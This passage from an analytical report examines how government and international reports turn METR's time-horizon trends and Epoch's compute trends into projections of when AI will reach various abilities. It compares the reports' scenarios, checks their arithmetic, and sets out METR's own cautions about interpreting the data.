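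Percentage scores also can't go above 100. The best models already answer about 95% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, so the test can show little further progress. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, although METR has to keep adding longer tasks to measure them.

METR's chart plots seven years of models, from GPT-2 onwards, on a single line. Fox shows it at both 50% and 80% success rates and points out that both versions have the same exponential shape. The chart is also easy to reproduce. The February Safety Report includes one showing the 80% horizons, and the UN panel adapted Epoch's version.

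METR has also updated its figures much more often than governments write reports. GO-Science could use a February 2026 result in a document published that June without commissioning any tests. But frequent updates can leave officials with a figure that METR later corrects, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

Press coverage probably did less to bring METR's time horizons to governments' attention than the number of articles suggests. METR's progress report for mid-2025 lists articles in more than ten outlets, including Reuters, *TIME* and *The Economist*, but several were about another METR study, in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers. Those articles could still have made METR familiar to officials who later came across its time-horizon chart.

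### How far the reports depend on one another

All the time horizons in these reports come from METR's tests, which would be expensive for a government to repeat, so it makes sense for any one report to cite METR. But a reader would be wrong to treat several of these reports as separate confirmations of METR's results.

The reports also cite and reproduce each other:

- GO-Science lists the February 2026 Safety Report among its references.
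- The same edition includes the OECD's scenarios, and its description of the slowest one, in which progress stalls, cites METR's original paper.
- The UN panel took its chart from Epoch AI, which had analysed METR's data.
- Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) republished the October update on a government website.

The Australian page names the country's representative on the expert panel and four Australian organisations that contributed. The representative and these organisations could comment on the use of the "over two hours" figure, but the page adds no Australian measurement to METR's. Someone searching government websites could still count the page as another official source.

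The same people often work on several of the reports. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also belong to the panel. AISI, one of METR's donors, supplied staff for the secretariat of both Safety Report publications and for GO-Science's project team.

Some of GO-Science's outside experts had also worked on the other reports. Hamish Hobbs was the lead author of the OECD scenarios. Sam Manning was in the Safety Report's writing group, and Anton Korinek, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo reviewed it informally. If these people share a mistaken view of how much METR's data can prove, further review by the same group is unlikely to reveal it.

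In discussing whether AI could speed up AI research, Bengio and colleagues write that agents beat people on two-hour research tasks but do worse on eight-hour ones. The United Nations panel makes almost the same point and names the test as RE-Bench. RE-Bench's tasks are also part of METR's time-horizon suite, so these results are not fully separate evidence from the time horizons.

Some of the caution in these reports also comes from METR. Bengio and colleagues cite a METR study which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. They rely on the same small group for evidence both that agents are improving quickly and that AI can be less useful in practice than its users believe.

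An error in METR's tests could therefore affect every report. If its figures for how long people take on long tasks were double the true times, the Safety Report's two hours, GO-Science's 12 hours and the UN panel's recent doubling time could all be wrong for the same reason. The reports would still appear to support each other. Outside researchers have tested METR's statistics, but they reused its tasks and most of its human times.

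A second set of tasks, timed by different people, would be a much stronger check. The ECI partly provides this because it uses other benchmarks, but it does not measure task length. AISI's measurements are more directly comparable because AISI also estimates how long a task agents can complete.

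## How do officials turn the trends into arrival expectations?

An *arrival expectation* is a statement of when AI will reach a named level of ability, such as month-long tasks or human-level work. To get one from Epoch's or METR's data, an official has to do four things:

1. Choose a starting value, such as a time horizon of 30 minutes in August 2025.
2. Choose a growth rate and an end date.
3. Calculate the value on that date.
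4. Decide what kind of AI the result describes, such as an assistant, a colleague or a human-level worker.

Only the third step is arithmetic. For time horizons, the formula is:

Future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

An official who starts with a target instead of a date can rearrange it:

Months until target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ starting horizon)

The second formula shows how errors in the other steps affect the calculated date. If the starting horizon is twice as long as it should be, the date comes one doubling time too early, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets because it applies to every doubling needed to reach them.

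In the fourth step, the official has to judge what an agent that completes half of a set of week-long software tasks could do at work. There is no formula for this, because that result does not correspond to any particular job.

### Hours by 2027, days by 2030

Bengio and colleagues project that AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They start from tasks that take people 30 minutes, which agents complete about 80% of the time, and assume that this length keeps doubling every seven months. The starting length is close to the 26 minutes that Hobbs and colleagues give for GPT-5, released in August 2025, at the same 80% success rate. Applying the doubling rate from August 2025 gives the following results.

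| Date | Doublings since August 2025 | 80% time horizon | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2.4 | 2.7 hours | One-third |
| December 2027 | 4.0 | 8 hours | 1 |
| January 2030 | 7.6 | 95 hours | 12 |
| December 2030 | 9.1 | 280 hours | 35 |

"Hours by 2027" fairly describes the results for that year. "Days by 2030" is correct but vague, because the horizon triples during 2030, from more than two working weeks to seven. An official who imagined a task of two or three days would expect much less than the trend implies. "Days" may mean 24-hour days, in which case the range is four to 12 days.

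The growth rate makes a much bigger difference. At METR's faster estimate, a doubling every 4.3 months, the same half-hour horizon would reach 46 hours in December 2027 and about 2,600 hours in January 2030. The 2030 figure is more than a year of full-time work, compared with 12 working days at the slower rate. METR calculated the faster rate from 50% horizons, but in its original data the 80% horizons grew at almost the same pace.

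In this chapter's key points, Bengio and colleagues write that, if the current rate of improvement continues, AI systems "will be able to complete" well-defined software tasks that take engineers multiple days. They leave out the 80% success rate, as they do in the report's opening list of developments.

### How much training compute by 2030?

The same chapter's two projections for training compute, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold growth by 2030, correspond to three and five years of fivefold growth (5³ and 5⁵). Bengio and colleagues do not explain the two-year difference. The lower figure might allow for physical limits, though that would not fully explain the difference. They describe the lower figure as growth that would not run into hard limits on energy, chips or data, but they also write that compute could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without such problems.

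A technical supplement to the chapter gives a third projection, that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. It comes from an Epoch study that assumed training compute would grow fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. The three projections are easier to compare when converted to FLOP with Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) and for Grok 4, the largest known run (5 × 10^26 FLOP).

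| Projection | Largest training run in 2030 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times Grok 4 | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | About 2 gigawatts |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | About 6 gigawatts |
| 3,000 times Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP | About 45 gigawatts |

The 6 gigawatts in the middle row come from Hobbs and colleagues, who used the same Epoch study. The other two power figures are rough because they assume equally efficient chips and training runs of the same length. Still, 45 gigawatts is more than twice what all the data centres in the United States use today (about 20 gigawatts, according to the same paper). It is also far above the 4–16 gigawatts that Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs to need in 2030, so their 3,000-fold projection is hard to reconcile with their own power estimate.

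Their projection for algorithms has a similar problem. They write that if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given model's performance with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But the upper end is sixfold a year, or about 1,300-fold over four years. Twofold or threefold yearly improvement would give a result closer to their range.

None of these numbers predicts what a model trained in 2030 could do. Developers have found that more compute predictably improves a model's technical scores, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the model's practical value may not rise as smoothly. Compute projections therefore mostly support arrival expectations indirectly, by giving officials reason to think that other trends can continue. In an annex to its scenarios, GO-Science notes that much of the growth in time horizons may come from growth in compute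 and could slow along with it. An official who extends METR's time-horizon trend to 2030 is probably also assuming that Epoch's compute trend continues.

### When could AI complete a month-long task?

A common target in these projections is a month of work, or about 167 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. GO-Science's most recent figure was a 50% horizon of 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings, which would happen around June 2027 if the horizon doubled every 4.3 months and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

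The confidence interval for that model runs from about 5 to 66 hours, so it is worth repeating the calculation from both ends.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Late 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 66 hours | Summer 2026 | November 2026 |

For a target this close, the starting value matters more than the growth rate. Switching between the two growth rates moves the middle estimate by about 10 months, while going from one end of the starting value's confidence interval to the other moves the date by 16 months at the faster rate and 26 months at the slower one.

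Both dates in the bottom row have passed, but that doesn't show whether 66 hours was too high. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not confirm a horizon of 167 hours with its current tasks.

The arrival date also depends on how a month is defined. Hobbs and colleagues count every hour of a calendar month, including nights and weekends, for a total of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. That is more than four times a working month. Starting from 12 hours, an agent would reach 730 hours in spring 2028 at the faster rate and summer 2029 at the slower one, 9 to 15 months later than it would reach a working month.

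In March 2025, METR told the US government that it projected AI would complete month-long tasks within five years, which was later than most of these dates. The horizon METR gave at the time was roughly 30 minutes. A working month is 8.4 doublings from there, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in early 2030. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 with the same doubling time gives a date almost two years earlier, because horizons had grown much faster than one doubling every seven months in between.

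### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030, each with a different assumption about METR's trend, rather than choosing a single growth rate. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios because they considered the future too uncertain. They drew on evidence available up to October 2025, including interviews with nine technical experts, and used the trend calculations to supplement the literature and expert judgement.

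Bengio and colleagues compared three of the scenarios to human roles, as the last column shows.

| Scenario | Assumption about the trend | 50% horizon for software in mid-2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more and stops | 4 hours | None; AI needs substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Useful assistants |
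| Progress continues | The horizon keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days | Expert collaborators |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Human-level remote workers |

The "24 days" are almost certainly 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues start from a horizon of 137 minutes. About eight doublings fit between their cut-off in October 2025 and mid-2030, which multiplies the horizon by 256, to roughly 585 hours. That is 24 days of 24 hours, but 73 eight-hour working days, or three and a half working months. This reading also fits their scenario where progress stalls, in which the horizon for science questions doubles from 741 minutes to just under 25 hours, which they list as one day.

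A policymaker could easily read 24 days as a little over a working month, which would understate the projection by a factor of about three. The paper's summary makes this misreading more likely because it describes AI in this scenario as able to perform many professional tasks that might take people a month.

In another way, the summary goes further than the calculation. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI that completes month-long professional tasks "with high reliability", but their 24-day figure assumes a 50% success rate on software tasks. Applying the same eight doublings to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes gives 111 hours, or two-thirds of a working month. The claims about high reliability and a wider range of work must therefore come from their judgement of how AI will develop, not from METR's trend.

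This also explains an apparent contradiction in the chapter by Bengio and colleagues. The chapter states in one place that, if progress continues, AI could do tasks that take people several days by 2030, and in another that it could do tasks that take them a month. Both figures assume a seven-month doubling time, but the first is for an 80% success rate, rounded down to a vague "days", and the second is for a 50% success rate.

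The accelerating scenario is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time, all future doublings together take 7 ÷ 0.1, or 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid such results by stopping their calculations at tasks one month long, because they do not consider task length a useful measure beyond that point.

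They also call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test others. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the scenario's human-level cognitive ability in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. A few years of data on models aren't enough to reliably distinguish these rates, yet the choice of rate shifts the estimated arrival by up to a decade.

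The paper repeats the exercise for six other kinds of task, whose horizons start at very different levels and grow at different rates. On one test of computer use, for example, the 50% horizon was only 1.8 minutes but doubled every four months. If progress continued, it would pass a calendar month by mid-2030, at least a 24,000-fold increase. The time Tesla cars could drive without human help doubled only every 20 months, and would reach about a day. Hobbs and colleagues warn that they had less data for these areas than for software, so the projected month for computer use is much more speculative than the one for programming.

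They describe AI in each scenario using the OECD's nine indicators of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If progress continues, AI scores 4 on six indicators and 3 on social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. If it accelerates, AI scores 5 on all but physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. The scores are hypothetical, and no formula connects them to the time horizons.

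The four scenarios have no probabilities, but when Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. The experts had little confidence in these predictions. Some also considered a plateau plausible, and some thought AI could surpass people by 2030.

### GO-Science's three trajectories

GO-Science built its five scenarios on three trajectories for AI's abilities, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply.

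In the slower trajectory, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days and performs like a competent assistant on well-defined work. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time. The middle trajectory describes more capable AI than the OECD scenario with almost the same name.

| If progress continues to 2030 | Hobbs and colleagues | GO-Science |
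|---|---|---|
| Length of task | About a month | A month or longer |
| Range of work | Many professional tasks in digital environments | Most tasks that a remote worker could perform |
| Compared with people | Below human level on all nine indicators | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks |

The phrase "remote worker" is particularly confusing because GO-Science uses it to describe AI if progress continues at its current pace, while Bengio and colleagues use it to describe AI if progress accelerates. One official could therefore tell a minister that AI will match remote workers by 2030 if current trends hold, and another could say that this would require faster progress, each citing a government-backed report.

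Part of the difference may come from the dates of the evidence. The OECD paper used a software horizon of just over two hours, while GO-Science, writing eight months later, had a figure of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, 12 hours in February 2026 becomes about 2,100 hours, or a full working year, by mid-2030. If it doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches about 26 working years. Both results fit GO-Science's "a month or longer", but both are far longer than a month.

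That gap supports GO-Science's statement that its more capable scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any one benchmark. GO-Science describes METR's data as one of many sources and says the data do not directly measure messier kinds of work. It reports "early signs" that the 12-hour horizon could rise to weeks-long tasks, but gives no date. An agent would reach two working weeks (80 hours) in early 2027 at the faster of the two growth rates and in September 2027 at the slower.

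GO-Science assigns no probabilities but still judges what is likely. Even its slowest trajectory has AI becoming substantially more capable than today's systems, so it has no equivalent of the OECD's plateau. It says AI systems "will likely" become more autonomous by 2030. It also gives a loose arrival expectation, that systems close to human level are likely to emerge in some strategically important areas within a few years.

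Departments that use scenarios can add their own judgements. The Department of Health and Social Care's baseline assumes highly capable AI, which is a reasonable way to prepare for a demanding future, but someone who saw only the department's plans might think GO-Science had predicted that future.

Officials who want probabilities can use opinion surveys instead of extending trends. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

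### "Soon" and "next year"

The UN's scientific panel wrote "soon" in its July 2026 report, although it had the figures for a dated projection. If time horizons double every four to seven months, as the panel reported, they grow tenfold in 13 to 23 months. A reader could take "soon" to mean roughly that, or any time this decade. The word avoids false precision, but it gives a government little help in deciding when to act, and nobody could later show it to be wrong.

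Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

Von der Leyen had been more cautious three months earlier in Paris. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that "some" expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May, she was saying that "we" expected this.

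As far as the available evidence shows, von der Leyen's source was not METR or Epoch. In November 2025, a group of scientists asked her in an open letter to withdraw the remark. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces the letter. The signatories write that the Commission disclosed the basis for the remark only after "a lengthy process". They understood from the disclosure that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. This account comes from her critics, but it is specific enough that the Commission could have corrected it if it was wrong.

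The letter had 73 signatories when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Shrishak and Birhane (2025) wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that it had more than 200 a week later. They argued that the Commission relied too heavily on the views of American technology executives. The signatories also asked von der Leyen to examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

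The scientists had good grounds to question the evidence. All three executives lead companies that gain when people expect rapid progress, and outsiders cannot check a forecast that comes without data or a method. The executives' views are still worth hearing because they know about unreleased products and research, and a commercial motive does not make the forecast false. Von der Leyen's remark is also hard to test against what AI achieved in 2026, because she did not define "human reasoning".

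METR's data would have supported a narrower statement. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 13 hours by December 2026. Von der Leyen could have told the conference that, by the end of the following year, AI agents might complete half of the software tasks that take a person a little over one and a half working days. Getting from that forecast to human reasoning would still have required the fourth step.

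Her complaint about the budget was that the EU had fixed 90% of its spending in advance and had too little room to respond to new technologies. That argument would be almost as strong even if human-level reasoning were ten years away, because the EU plans its budgets over many years and the date is so uncertain.

In her yearly address to the European Parliament in September 2026, von der Leyen linked rapid progress to a different policy. She announced that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of frontier AI development, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026).

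## What do the authors warn against inferring?

METR's staff have often had to correct what people conclude from their chart. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, METR technical staff member Sydney Von Arx said people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. One of the 2025 paper's main authors listed common misreadings in a note for METR. Most involve going from a test result to a claim about work, as officials do when they use a trend to estimate when a capability will arrive.

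### Working alone and delegating

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for ten hours. An agent that repeats short, easy steps could run unsupervised for a weekend and still have a horizon of a few minutes.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. It therefore treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A government department with 100,000 short forms to process may therefore need only an agent that handles a single form reliably, rather than an agent with a long time horizon.

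A time horizon of a certain length also doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Whether delegating saves time depends largely on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of a set of eight-hour tasks, and a person has to redo the rest. If checking takes an hour, each task takes an average of five hours of human time (one for checking, plus half of eight), three fewer than without the agent. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to nine, an hour more than without the agent.

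In its note on limitations, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To convert time horizons into time saved, researchers would need data that METR's benchmark doesn't collect on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

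### Different kinds of work

When METR's researchers applied the same method outside software, they found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent reads a screen and clicks on things. This was partly because the models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

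With a 40- to 100-fold gap, a 12-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on computer use. If both horizons doubled every seven months, computer use would be three to four years behind software. If the computer-use horizon instead doubled every four months, the rate Hobbs and colleagues used for one computer-use test, it would reach 12 hours in about two years. An official could therefore be wrong either to expect office automation now or to rule it out for the next decade.

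Task length can also be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed within software. SWE-Lancer, a test from OpenAI, uses freelance programming jobs with known prices. Expensive jobs should generally take longer, so models should fail them more often, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR's note says the reason is unclear.

METR expects time horizons to vary by several powers of ten across all economically valuable tasks, so there is no single time horizon for AI as a whole.

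### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, as its messiness ratings showed. When METR launched the measure in March 2025, agents with horizons of up to about an hour could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR wrote then that it was unclear how the rise in measured ability corresponded to real-world impact.

Part of the difference comes from automatic scoring. A program can check whether code produces the right output, but people who maintain the code also care whether it is readable and properly documented. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped "substantially" when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A similar drop is likely when officials use agents for reports or casework, where there may be no automatic test.

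AI companies also train their models on tasks that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build program-scored tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, which would be hard, according to METR's note.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with tasks that require judgement. Press accounts emphasised that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Models have therefore improved at designing evaluations, although there are too few judgement tasks to show how quickly. Matt Putz of METR called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth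 of Human Work*).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI's performance on tests with its performance at work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

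Naam's comparison is good evidence that test results overstate how reliably agents do real work, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR had not measured them. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, an agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam discusses both objections and still concludes that forecasters should give more weight to company data.

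### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR has also tested directly whether AI saves experienced people time. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them taking an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they thought it had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This result is compatible with METR's rising time horizons, because the developers knew their projects well and agents did not. It is also easy to misuse, because it describes tools that developers have since replaced.

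METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Start of trial | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

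Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own these results don't prove that AI saved time. METR also considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

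The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

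In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (the range of medians from three versions of the question). The median estimate of the speedup was threefold. METR had expected speed to rise more than value, because people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick but don't matter much. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes when it would never have been worth a day's work.

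These estimates are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold gain. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

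Evidence from one company suggests larger gains than the trials did. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

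*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. The estimate measures the company's rate of progress, not how quickly one person finishes a task, so it can't replace the 19% slowdown found in the 2025 trial. But an official who cites that trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is using evidence that METR considers out of date.

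### Horizons of months and years

Longer time horizons are harder to interpret. METR's test tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. An agent with a three-year time horizon might be able to do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or it might be able to do the whole project without any. METR can't tell which, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person.

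Researchers could also get different trends by choosing different sets of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always increase its difficulty for AI by the same amount. They recommend publishing diagnostic charts alongside any time horizon, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

Forecasts of these distant horizons also depend on whether progress speeds up. There is a good argument that it eventually must. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can, would arguably have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. But the argument doesn't show when the speed-up will begin or how strong it will be.

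A well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has a setting for this called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR points out that changing this setting can move the model's forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. One METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the model to forecast when AI could do nearly all AI research, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026).

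A simpler calculation shows why the setting matters so much. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months

When d is exactly 1, the total is n × T. Nine doublings turn a 12-hour horizon into about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026, with an assumed first doubling time of seven months.

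| Each doubling takes | d | Time for nine doublings | Date of a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 0.8 | 30 months | August 2028 |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | 43 months | September 2029 |
| The same time | 1.0 | 63 months | May 2031 |
| 10% more time | 1.1 | 95 months | January 2034 |

The dates in the four cases are more than five years apart, but in all four the first two doublings take between 12.6 and 14.7 months. METR could not detect a difference that small, because the confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of ten.

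### Epoch's cautions

Epoch AI's best-known trend, the growth in training compute, measures an input. A fivefold increase in compute doesn't mean that models become five times as capable or do five times as much useful work. The model trained with the most compute isn't always the best, either, as OpenAI showed when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute.

The projections in Epoch's report on AI in 2030 are also conditional, because they extend current trends on the assumption that developers can get the money, power and data they would need. If any of these runs short, compute could grow more slowly than projected, even if Epoch measured past growth correctly.

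The condition about money is demanding. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million in early 2026. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year, as on Epoch's current dashboard, a run in 2030 would cost about $75 billion. At the 2.4-fold rate in Epoch's 2024 study, it would cost about $17 billion. Anyone who quotes the 2030 compute figure is also assuming that investors will spend roughly that much. Most official reports give the compute and cost figures far apart, if they give both.

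Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but it warns that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and computers can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Epoch found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, another test in its analysis. One possible reason is that models take this test without external tools, whereas developers have recently trained them to use tools. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration.

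Epoch's analysis does not support using the recent acceleration in coding to bring forward a government forecast of when AI will arrive in health care or law.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

Many critics object to the success rate behind METR's headline figure. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that an agent that completes half of its 16-hour tasks can be extremely useful to a programmer who checks everything and throws away the failures, but would be a disaster if its work went straight to customers. The post estimates that companies need a success rate between 95% and 99.9% for unsupervised commercial use, depending on the field.

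Many government services belong in the second group, and the headline horizon is the wrong measure for them. A tax authority, for example, could not let an agent make decisions that were wrong half the time, or even one time in 20, unless it had an easy way to find the mistakes.

METR says it cannot measure 99% horizons with its current tasks, partly because even a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people accurately.

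METR's existing curve doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the fivefold difference that METR found in its original paper, the curve's formula gives a horizon of about four minutes at 95% and 35 seconds at 99%. These numbers come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and METR knows that the shape fits badly for very easy tasks, where agents sometimes fail unexpectedly.

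METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. If it is right, requiring a higher success rate would delay automation rather than prevent it. A 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one would be nearly eight doublings behind. That is a delay of four and a half years if horizons double every seven months, or a little under three years if they double every 4.3 months.

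The evidence for that expectation is weaker than it looks, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve. The two horizons would therefore tend to move together even if agents' rare failures were not becoming rarer.

In its study of modelling choices, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people, too, fail at between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. A department should compare an agent's error rate with that of its current staff, and consider whether its existing checks would catch the agent's mistakes. The critics are right that it can't do this with a 50% horizon, but it couldn't do it with a 99% horizon from a software benchmark either.

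### Have the trends understated progress?

So far, officials who followed METR's original trend would have underestimated progress on METR's own tests. According to METR's note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out. A seven-month doubling time would have given only 2.4-fold growth.

METR's staff have made the same mistake in their own forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, so Cotra's forecast already allowed for faster recent growth.

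Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 32 hours in December if it doubled every seven months, and about 60 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months.

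The new starting point was very uncertain. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, as Understanding AI reported. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally but found the individual results persuasive. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably.

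Later results supported Cotra's change of mind. Faisal cites a report in *The Information* that by November, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of the range Cotra had thought likely in January. The comparison is only approximate, because METR had changed its tasks by then and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

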